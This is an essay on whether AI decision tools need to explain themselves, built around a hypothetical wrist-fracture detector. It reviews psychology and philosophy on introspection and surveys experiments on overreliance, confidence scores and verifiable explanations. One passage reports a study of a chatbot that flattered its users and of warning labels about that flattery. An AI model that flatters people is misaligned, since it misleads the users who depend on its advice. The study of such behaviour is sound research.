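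The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (1977). In one study, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it might have played a part when asked directly.

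In another of their studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Most of those who saw the cold version found the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. They said these traits had made them like the teacher less, although the experiment showed that disliking the teacher had made them find the traits irritating.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but adds that no empirical research programme continues its work. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. The stockings also gave people no good reason to choose one over another, whereas a broken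 bone gives a radiologist a good reason to diagnose a fracture. The study therefore shows that sincere people can be wrong about their reasons, but not how often trained professionals are. Experiments that plant hints in questions to language models have a similar limitation.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics of introspection have misread the stockings study, because introspection is meant to observe the process of deciding, not its psychological causes. This may be a sound defence of introspection, but someone refused a bank loan wants to know what caused the refusal.

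Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues believe people are more concerned about algorithms because they mistakenly think they understand how humans make decisions. If so, that would explain why the double standard is popular, but there could still be good reasons for it.

### Günther and Kasirzadeh on responsibility for design

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, offer such a reason:

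1. Decisions with serious effects should be as transparent as people can make them at a reasonable cost.
2. Engineers can often explain how an algorithm's design led to a result, whereas nobody can yet do this reliably for a brain.
3. People choose an algorithm's design and can change it, so they are more responsible for its results than for what other people decide.
4. So algorithms should meet a higher standard by default, although other considerations can override it.

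Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. In the language of beliefs and aims, the flight software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to push its nose down. But to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor.

This is a good argument for making design explanations available to manufacturers and investigators, but it doesn't show that every user needs them. The example also favours the argument, because engineers could trace the fault to a specific design choice. They often can't do this with neural networks, so design explanations are hardest to obtain for the systems that cause most of the dispute.

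Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that AI cannot always provide ordinary reasons. An image-recognition network may combine the colours of several pixels in a formula that corresponds to no human concept. Nobody can then say what the network "believes" or check whether an approximate explanation is faithful. They conclude that only design explanations are possible for such systems.

Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* sets a less demanding standard. An approximate explanation is acceptable if it is brief and predicts the system's behaviour no worse than the reasons people give predict their decisions. In one case, researchers found that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. This explanation is simple, and anyone can see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. But Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how accurately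 the reasons people give reflect their motives, so the benchmark is vague. He also accepts that deeper explanations are sometimes needed, such as when a system relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of. If neither kind of explanation is available, test results would help the nurse, but a list of the network's weights would not.

### Peters on being held to one's reasons

Uwe Peters (2022) accepts that people sometimes invent reasons, but argues that giving a reason affects what they do next:

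1. When people give a reason for a decision, others expect them to act on it in future and criticise them if they do not.
2. People usually try to meet this expectation, so a reason that was inaccurate at first can become accurate.
3. A program that explains a model's outputs does not influence how the model produces later ones.
4. So human reasons can sometimes predict future decisions better than explanations of a model can.

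Peters discusses experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked participants to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. When they chose again later, they kept picking the face they had defended. In a similar study of opinions on policy, the changed opinions were still present a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

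Peters contrasts this with a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity while a separate program attributes its predictions to age. Age and ethnicity are correlated, so the explanation may often predict the right result. But the explanation will stay false until a programmer corrects it, whereas a parole officer who gave age as the reason would tend to rely on age from then on.

This supports Peters's modest conclusion that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. But the experiments concern faces and opinions, not professional decisions, and the participants were consistent only in defending a choice they had been tricked into thinking they had made. Peters also infers that people mostly keep to their stated reasons from the fact that others seldom accuse them of inconsistency, but outsiders rarely see enough of an official's decisions to notice. The commitment may also come too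 late for the person who asked. If a loan officer invents a reason for refusing one applicant and then applies it to the next fifty, the first applicant still does not know why the bank refused.

Peters adds that experts' hunches often come from rules they once learned consciously, so a judgement they cannot explain may still rest on good reasons. The fracture tool was trained on X-rays that radiologists had labelled, so it tends to reproduce their verdicts, but not necessarily on the same grounds.

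### Stated uses, familiar errors and repeated errors

Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, and its leaflet lists who should not take it. The comparison with medicines therefore supports relying on an AI system only if someone has tested it for a stated use, as London accepts. The fracture tool might qualify for use on adults' wrists, but a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has tested on X-rays does not.

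Errors also differ in how familiar they are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that we should judge a decision-maker's hidden processes by whether they are stable, uniform and safe. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are much alike. AI systems have different designs, data and goals, and they change quickly. They may therefore make harmful decisions that no person would make, or discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Hill concludes that AI should be more transparent than people. At the clinic, everyone knows that a tired radiologist can miss a faint crack, but few would expect a tool to flag a healthy wrist because of a letter in the corner of the image.

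However, familiar errors can also do great harm, as prejudice does. The argument also depends on what AI systems are like now, since Hill accepts that the difference might disappear if AI changed as slowly as people do and its hidden processes became as predictable as theirs.

Finally, copies of a model share its faults. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues for scrutinising algorithms more closely than people, partly because algorithms make identical decisions across thousands of cases. Wide use does not by itself make a tool worse than the people it replaces. Among 3,000 children with fractures, a tool that misses 30% of fractures would miss 900, but so would nurses with the same miss rate. A second nurse, however, may catch what the first one missed. If two nurses each missed 30% independently, both would miss only 9% of the fractures. The real figure would be higher, because some fractures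 are hard for anyone to see, but a second clinic with the same tool might miss nearly all of the same 900. On the other hand, correcting the model once can improve it at every clinic.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's ruling also affects a whole country, and that high stakes justify a stricter standard for people and machines alike. They are right about the principle, but it implies that a widely used tool should face stricter tests than one nurse. Manufacturers must already run trials before they sell a drug to millions of people, while nobody runs a clinical trial of each new doctor. The fracture tool assesses individual patients, as a doctor does, but its reach is closer to a drug's, and that reach should determine how much testing it needs.

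### What testing and consistent reasons would change

Suppose the fracture tool had a stated use, passed trials on adults and children, and was retested after every major update. The objection about stated uses would disappear. The objection about unfamiliar errors would weaken, because years of monitored use would reveal the tool's typical mistakes. Repeated errors would remain a concern, since every clinic would share any rare fault the trials had missed. Günther and Kasirzadeh's point about responsibility would also remain. When an approved drug harms patients, investigators still look for the cause, and the manufacturer should be able to help them find it.

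Trials would not resolve Peters's objection, because they do not ensure that a system follows the reasons it gives. A model simple enough to read already does this, since its stated rule is the one it applies. For a chatbot, the clinic could store each explanation and have other software test it. If the chatbot wrote that a marker had played no part, the software could remove the marker and check whether the answer changed. The clinic could then reject explanations that failed the test, or the developer could retrain the chatbot. This would largely resolve Peters's objection about prediction, but a system that consistently applied a bad rule would still repeat the same error at every clinic.

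A person would still have to answer for the result. Zerilli and colleagues argue that penalties exist to correct bad motives, which machines do not have. But a patient with a badly healed wrist may also want an apology, compensation or a change in the clinic's practice, and only people and institutions can provide these.

The nurse already relies on drugs and colleagues without complete explanations, so the lack of a reason for each output is not enough to rule out a tool. But the nurse does need evidence that someone has tested the tool for this use, on similar patients, and against what the clinic would do without it. The example of aspirin gives the nurse no reason to rely on a tool that lacks that evidence.

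The comparison is weaker for the patient, who can refuse a drug or ask a doctor to justify a decision but may not know that the clinic used the tool. *Beyond Explanation* points out that lawyers can cross-examine a person but not an algorithm, and argues that affected people should therefore be able to test how changing the input would change the result. In high-risk cases, licensed representatives could do this for them without the company disclosing how the system works internally. If the tool missed a fracture, a representative could check whether it would have drawn a box on a slightly brighter copy of the same X-ray. The patient would still have to ask the clinic why it relied on the tool and who will pay for the treatment.

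## Whether explanations help people catch AI errors

The most practical argument for giving users an AI's reasons is that reasons help them catch errors as they happen. If the fracture tool misses a break, a representative who tests it afterwards may help the patient get compensation, but a nurse who noticed the error at the time could have prevented the harm. Those who think operational understanding is enough can reply that the nurse gains more from knowing where the tool tends to fail. This disagreement is partly about facts, and researchers have run many experiments in which some people see only an AI's answer and others also see an explanation.

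### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

The two rates that matter most are agreement, the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and recovery, the share of its wrong answers that people reject in favour of the right one. Suppose two nurses each read 100 X-rays with a tool that is right about 80 of them. The first nurse follows every output, so agreement is 100% and recovery is zero. The second accepts 70 of the 80 right outputs and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so agreement is 87.5% and recovery is 50%. Both nurses end up with 80 correct readings, even though only the second caught any of the tool's errors.

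A person's accuracy is p × a + (1 − p) × r, where p is the share of cases the AI gets right, a is the agreement rate (how often the person is right when the AI is right) and r is the recovery rate (how often the person is right when the AI is wrong). When p is high, anything that makes people follow the AI more often tends to raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at recognising its mistakes. Explanations help people tell good advice from bad only if they raise one rate without lowering the other by as much.

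Even these rates can mislead, because someone who repeats an AI's mistake might have made the same mistake alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. On items the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer made the same mistake about 70% of the time. But people who saw no AI answer were wrong on a little over half of such items, so the AI can have caused only some of the mistakes. Many researchers therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used this kind of design.

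Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that such measures judge people partly by luck. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person is sensible to follow the AI when unsure, but the usual measure counts this as overreliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people follow the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right. Their objection is a good reason not to blame a nurse for a single missed fracture, but over many cases, agreement and recovery still show whether people can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

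Questionnaires are cheaper than either approach, and many researchers ask people how much they trust a system or how well they understand it. Raees and Papangelis argue that the answers cannot replace measures of behaviour. A person may trust a system because it usually agrees with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that features of a task can change how much people rely on an AI without changing how much they say they trust it. It also notes that people tend to dislike methods that make them think harder about the AI's advice, although these methods can reduce overreliance. If the manufacturer of the fracture tool reports that nurses trust it more when it gives reasons, the clinic cannot tell from this how many fractures the nurses will miss.

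### Written reasons for predictions about income and exams

In a well-known 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), teams of people and AI did no better with explanations than with just the AI's answer and its confidence. Later results followed the same pattern. Language models can now write fluent explanations in ordinary prose, and newer experiments test whether these work better.

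Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online for *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half predicted whether a person in a census earned more than a certain amount, and the other half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Each participant read a short table of facts, such as the person's age and education, and saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model was right about 70% of the time on the students and slightly more often on the incomes.

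The researchers divided the participants for each task into four groups of 40. One group saw only the prediction, while the other three also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read them. After some practice, everyone made 20 predictions, rated their confidence in each, and then learned whether they had been right.

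Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help. It also did not fall as the explanations became more persuasive, although the researchers had expected it to. But people followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The increase for somewhat persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

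More reliance on a model that is usually right should have improved accuracy a little. To find out why it did not, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at the right and wrong predictions. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. With explanations, however, they followed both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy. In another unplanned comparison, about 30% of people outperformed the model with a bare prediction or a neutral explanation, and about 23% did so with a persuasive one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

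Chen and colleagues obtained similar results with their tutors and lay participants. Written reasons increased overreliance and made people less likely to reject right answers, with no significant effect on accuracy. They also slowed the tutors from about 6 seconds per item, with the AI's answer alone, to about 10. Highlighting the relevant words in the text did not increase overreliance, but it slowed people just as much and did not significantly improve accuracy.

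### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In their first experiment, 27 master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either written text or a heat map of the regions that had most influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each step, and the researchers paid them for correct answers.

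| Step | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy but not their confidence, and the explanation raised only their confidence. In a further analysis of cases where the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy was about 34% both before and after they saw the explanation. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

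The second experiment used 100 students and ten puzzles, chosen so that the AI answered six correctly. The 20 students who worked without the AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Four other groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map or the probability that the AI gave to each option. These groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Students with written explanations accepted 84% of the AI's right answers and corrected 16% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities accepted 76% of the right answers and corrected 38% of the wrong ones. The difference in correction rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

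Language-model explanations did much better in the third experiment, which used logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers again chose ten questions so that it was right about six. They assigned 20 students to each kind of help:

| What students saw | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Accuracy |
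|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is one of the strongest results in favour of explanations. Only the last group did better than the AI would have done by itself, and its accuracy was 24 points higher than that of students who saw only the answer. By the formula for accuracy, about 16 of those points came from accepting more of the AI's right answers (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones (0.4 × 20). Even with the explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

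Nobody answered the law-school questions without AI, so the experiment did not measure how much any kind of help improved on working alone. It is also unclear why explanations worked here but not on the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can easily compare a written argument with a written question, but have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. That is plausible, and would make written explanations of X-rays less likely to help. But the two experiments also used different AI models and different explanations, and any of these differences could be responsible.

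### Two assessments from the same model

Another way to explain an AI's answer is to break it into parts. The fracture tool could give separate answers for the front and side views of a wrist before combining them. If the two answers differed, the nurse would have a reason to look more closely.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by asking 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Three car experts supplied the right answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical details and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and some people also saw the two separate verdicts, written explanations, or both. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make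 it more likely to be right.

People who saw only the combined verdict judged 61.8% of the cars correctly, compared with 66.9% for those who saw everything. Most of this improvement came from following the AI more often. Agreement with the AI when it was right rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while recovery when it was wrong fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Because the AI was right three times in four, the gain was larger than the loss (0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 percentage points). If it had been right only 40% of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have fallen by about one point. Every group did worse than someone who always followed the AI, who would have judged about 75% of the cars correctly.

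Showing people the separate verdicts changed their behaviour only when the verdicts agreed. They then accepted more correct advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but corrected fewer errors (25.0%, down from 37.5%). People apparently treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share the same mistakes. A nurse could be misled in the same way if the tool reported "fracture" for both views of a wrist, because the second verdict would add less information than a second radiologist's opinion.

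The written explanations did slightly better. They increased agreement by about five points, and the small drop in recovery was not significant. But they did not help people catch errors either. Mishra and colleagues suggest that both kinds of information described how the AI reached its verdict and added no evidence about the car. They see a parallel in an earlier finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors.

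### Confidence scores, stated accuracy and warnings

An AI system can report its confidence in an answer instead of giving reasons. This would help if its confidence were lower when it was wrong and if people knew the right answer in those cases, but often one of these conditions fails. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people sensibly accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but they did not make better decisions because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. On the law-school questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why the group that saw probabilities did no better than the group that saw only the answer.

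People may also make poor use of informative scores. After the second puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues calculated how well a simple rule would have done if it accepted the AI's answer whenever the most probable option was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles, compared with 60.5% for the students who had seen the same probabilities. The researchers used answers they had already collected, so the rule still needs a test on new participants.

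Showing more detail about where an answer is uncertain can discourage users from looking elsewhere for evidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw the uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Shading words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

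People who are told a system's overall accuracy may not act on it. Cohen and colleagues told the students in their first experiment that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. A student who believes this and solves 37% of the puzzles alone should nearly always adopt the AI's answer, yet the students' final accuracy stayed below 50%. Those least sure of their own answer switched to a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those most sure. The 76% figure was also a poor guide because it averaged the results of two systems, one of which had solved 88% of its test puzzles and the other 10 of 16.

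Experience may influence people more than such figures do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that made mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. People who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although a tool that fails at something easy may have unexpected weaknesses. If most of the fracture tool's errors concern children, the nurse would do better to keep using it for adults' wrists than to use it less for everyone.

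Findings on warnings conflict. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI did not change what people thought of it. Banners that warned of the flattery made people think it less objective, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen helped people rely on a language model more appropriately. The tasks may explain the difference. The 2025 experiment used logic questions, whose answers people can check more easily than a chatbot's opinion of their own conduct.

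The leaflet for the fracture tool lists the patients and injuries on which the tool does badly. None of these scores, figures and banners does that, so their mixed results are only weak evidence against operational understanding. They are still another reason for the clinic to test the leaflet on its nurses first.

### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld offer the leading account of why explanations so often fail. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations describe its reasoning without letting them do so.

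Their main example is a maze in which an AI says a path leads from the entrance to the exit. To check this without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze, which takes as long as working without the AI. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. In an experiment of this type by Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighted paths helped people and AI do better together than either did alone. By contrast, an AI that calls a film review positive may highlight "the special effects wowed me", but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the critic liked the film.

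Fok and Weld support this account with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that in 24 of these tasks, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those 24, people working with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five tasks, the explanation did allow verification, and people working with the AI did better than either alone in all five.

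This pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Their table lists the written explanations in Bansal and colleagues' logic task as not allowing verification. In their law-school experiment, Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that work, which brought only a modest and uncertain improvement, while ChatGPT-5's explanations brought a large one. Both were written arguments about the same kind of question. Perhaps the language model set out each step more clearly, so students could check it with less effort. But unless someone measures the effort of checking separately, for instance by timing people, Fok and Weld's account can explain either result after the fact.

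A fact-checking experiment fits the account better, though it does not prove it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as its construction used. Some also saw a written explanation. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based each verdict on without leaving the page. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Nearly two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to other websites, 10% to 28% of people followed them.

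Participants followed 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and neither rate differed significantly with the type of explanation. Explanations therefore did not cause overreliance when evidence was close at hand, but they did not help people spot errors either. Written explanations did replace some checking, since just over half of the participants who had one opened every document, compared with 83% of those who did not. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use the evidence less. Every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents improved decisions. Participants could also avoid an error without penalty by choosing more research, whereas a nurse who sends every doubtful patient to hospital wastes appointments.

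If the verification account is right, an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful to how the AI reached its answer. It only has to direct the nurse to a break that the nurse can then see. On this account, the best explanations let people check the answer themselves, so they don't have to rely on the AI.

The fracture tool can offer this kind of help only when it finds a fracture and draws a box showing the nurse where to look. When it displays "no fracture detected", there is no location to mark, and the nurse can verify the result only by searching the whole image. Similarly, an AI can prove that a maze has a way out by drawing the path, but it cannot prove by drawing a path that there is no way out. The outputs that are most dangerous for patients are therefore the hardest to explain usefully. For these, pressing on the bone or taking a second X-ray from another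 angle is likely to be a better check than any explanation of the tool's reasoning.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often say explanations are helpful, even in experiments where the explanations do not improve their decisions. One likely reason is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how something works better than they do. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed that people become much less confident that they know how a zip or a bicycle works once they are asked to explain it in detail.

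*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar experiment with AI by Chromik and colleagues. After reading explanations of a model's behaviour, people felt they understood the model but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found that people read unstated things into explanations and are overconfident when they do. The explanations that were easiest to understand were also more likely to be misinterpreted.

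A nurse at the clinic who sees the tool highlight a line across the bone may conclude that it looks only for such lines. But the highlight is evidence only that the line mattered in this image. On the next X-ray, the letter in the corner may raise the score. The clinic could check whether nurses have made this mistake by showing them new X-rays and asking them to predict what the tool will display. A questionnaire about how well they understand the tool would probably miss it.

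The illusion may also contribute to the visual puzzle results, where explanations raised confidence without changing accuracy. But Cohen and colleagues asked students how sure they were of their answers, not how well they understood the AI. Someone can become more confident simply because a fluent argument supports the answer they have already chosen.

### Participants, tasks and models in these experiments

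Few of these experiments resemble work at a clinic. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay people or online workers, and 7 only simulated the AI. Cohen and colleagues used groups of 20 students, too few to detect small differences. Most sessions lasted half an hour or less, so they are weak evidence of how people behave after using a tool for months. The participants lost at most a little money by being wrong. Those in Marusich and colleagues' study also learned the right answer after every decision, whereas a nurse may never hear about a missed fracture that another hospital found a week later.

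The AI in these experiments also made far more mistakes than a good medical tool should. In most of the experiments, it was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases, which gave researchers enough errors to study but also regularly reminded participants to be careful. A nurse whose tool is wrong about one wrist in 50 might use it for weeks without seeing a mistake. If people rely more on an AI when they have seen few errors, as Anthis and colleagues' results suggest, recovery could be even lower at the clinic than in the laboratory.

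Newer models have replaced those in the experiments. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with more recent models, found them similar to the originals and did not expect them to change the results much. The law-school result is a reason to doubt that expectation, since a newer model's explanations did better there than an expert's. More capable models may write explanations that are easier to check, but those explanations may also make the remaining errors more convincing.

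Professional training does not guarantee that people will judge better when to rely on an AI, either. In Chen and colleagues' study, trained tutors copied fewer of the AI's mistakes than lay participants, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Overall, the tutors judged 71% of the items correctly and the lay participants 75%, while the AI was correct on about 80%. Nurses who know a lot about wrists might catch more of the fracture tool's errors and still lose accuracy by overruling it when it is right.

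## How much understanding is enough in a given case

Experts become less accurate when they overrule a tool that is right, and checking every output takes time. A nurse who took a second X-ray of every wrist would miss very few fractures, but would keep other patients waiting and expose many people to unnecessary radiation. How much the nurse needs to understand about the fracture tool therefore depends partly on how much delay and harm a check would cause, how much harm an error would cause, and how likely the tool is to be wrong about the particular patient.

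### A threshold for relying without a check

Let p be the chance that this output is right, c the cost of checking it, and L the loss if the nurse acts on a wrong output. Suppose for now that a check always reveals an error in time to prevent the loss. A nurse who checks pays c whether or not the tool was right. A nurse who relies on the output pays nothing if it is right and L if it is wrong, which comes to (1 − p) × L on average. Relying is cheaper when (1 − p) × L < c, or equivalently when

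p > 1 − c/L

Only the ratio of the harm from a missed fracture to the burden of a check matters, so the nurse can measure both in money, minutes or any other unit. If a missed fracture is 50 times as bad as a check, the nurse should rely only on outputs with more than a 98% chance of being right. Weather forecasters use the same reasoning to advise farmers when to pay for frost protection.

Suppose that the tool is right about 99% of clear images and 79% of blurred ones, and that four-fifths of images are clear. Its overall accuracy is then 95% (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79). A check costs 10. An uninformed nurse knows only the overall figure, while an informed nurse also knows that blurred images are the weak spot and can recognise them. Each follows the threshold:

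| Loss from an error (L) | Threshold for p | Uninformed nurse | Informed nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | Relies on everything, loses 5 per patient | Checks blurred images, loses 2.8 |
| 500 | 98% | Checks everything, loses 10 | Checks blurred images, loses 6 |
| 2,000 | 99.5% | Checks everything, loses 10 | Checks everything, loses 10 |

In the top row, the informed nurse loses 0.8 per patient from errors on clear images (0.8 × 0.01 × 100) and 2 from checking blurred ones (0.2 × 10). In the bottom row, even clear images fall short of the threshold, so knowing about blur doesn't help.

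Understanding has value here only when it changes what the nurse does. It would be worth nothing if L were below about 48, because both nurses would then rely on every output. Its value is highest, at 6.4 per patient, when L is 200 and the overall figure gives the uninformed nurse no reason to prefer relying on the output over not relying on it. If a course on the tool's weak spots costs 220 per nurse, it recovers its cost after 100 patients when L is 100 and after 55 when L is 500, but never when L is 2,000.

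Raees and Papangelis would not call the uninformed nurse's behaviour appropriate reliance, even in the top row, because someone who follows an accurate system every time is merely complying with it. The nurse cannot tell the tool's good outputs from its bad ones, but nobody who knew only the overall figure could do better by checking more. The clinic should therefore give the nurse better information before asking for more scepticism.

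### How transparency, audits and explanations change the decision

Transparency helps the user sort cases into groups with different values of p. In the hospital test described earlier, about one in 70 adult wrists had a fracture after the tool displayed "no fracture detected", compared with one in eight children's wrists or hands. The nurse can apply these figures directly. Relying on the result for an adult's wrist makes sense if a missed fracture is less than 70 times as bad as a second X-ray, but for a child it makes sense only if a missed fracture is less than eight times as bad.

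An audit makes such figures credible. Suppose the manufacturer claims 99% accuracy on clear images, but the nurse thinks it equally likely that the true figure is 95%. The nurse's best estimate of p is therefore 97%, which is below the threshold when L is 500. The nurse then has to check clear images as well as blurred ones, a loss of 10 per patient. An independent audit that confirmed the manufacturer's figure would reduce the loss to 6 without any change to the tool.

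An explanation can help by changing p for a single patient. Suppose the tool draws a box on a blurred image, and 79% of such boxes are right. The tool also highlights the area that most affected its score. In tests, the highlight fell on the bone for 90% of right boxes and 30% of wrong ones. If it falls on the bone, the chance that the box is right rises to 92% (0.711 ÷ 0.774). If it falls elsewhere, the chance drops to 35%. With L at 100, the nurse can now rely on the box when the highlight is on the bone. With L at 500, the nurse would check in both cases, so the highlight makes no difference.

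On a clear image, where 99% of boxes are right, the same highlight on the bone would raise p to 99.7%. The nurse could then rely on the box even with L at 2,000, where knowing about blur did not help. An explanation can therefore be useful even when general knowledge of a tool's limits is not.

This benefit depends on how often the highlight falls on the bone when the box is wrong. If it falls there as often as when the box is right, the nurse learns nothing from it and p does not change. In many of the experiments on AI advice, people accepted more wrong answers when they saw explanations, perhaps because they raised their estimate of p without good reason.

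### Whether high stakes change what the nurse knows

The threshold concerns what the nurse should do. Some philosophers think that stakes also affect what a person knows or may justifiably believe, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Its best-known support is a pair of stories about Hannah, who drives to her bank on a Friday to deposit a cheque. She sees long queues and decides to return the next day, because she remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. Little depends on the cheque in the first story, but a late deposit would be disastrous in the second. Her evidence is the same in both, and the bank will in fact be open. Yet many people want to say that Hannah knows this in the first story but not in the second, where she ought to check the opening hours.

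Schmidt and Blatt use the bank cases to fill a gap in computational reliabilism, which does not specify how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They suggest that true beliefs must at least outnumber false ones. If pragmatic encroachment is correct, the required rate rises with the moral stakes, and it may differ between missed fractures and false alarms. As the stakes rise, people must also give more thorough reasons for thinking the process is reliable. The manufacturer's test results might be enough for a nurse reading an X-ray of a sore fingertip, but not for one deciding whether a surgeon's hand is broken.

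Purists reject this view. According to *Are folks purists or pragmatic encroachers*, they hold that whether someone knows something should depend only on factors relevant to truth, such as belief, evidence and reliability. Purists can agree that Hannah should check the opening hours, because practical concerns affect what she should do. But they need to explain why it seems right for her to say she doesn't know.

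Roeber lists several explanations that purists can offer. The word "know" may express a stricter standard in a conversation about serious risks. It may be misleading for Hannah to claim knowledge even if she has it. Or worry may have weakened her belief. Roeber adds that changing only what Hannah says in the high-stakes story can lead people to think that she does know, so they may be responding to her words and not to the stakes. Experiments on how ordinary people judge such cases have not settled the dispute.

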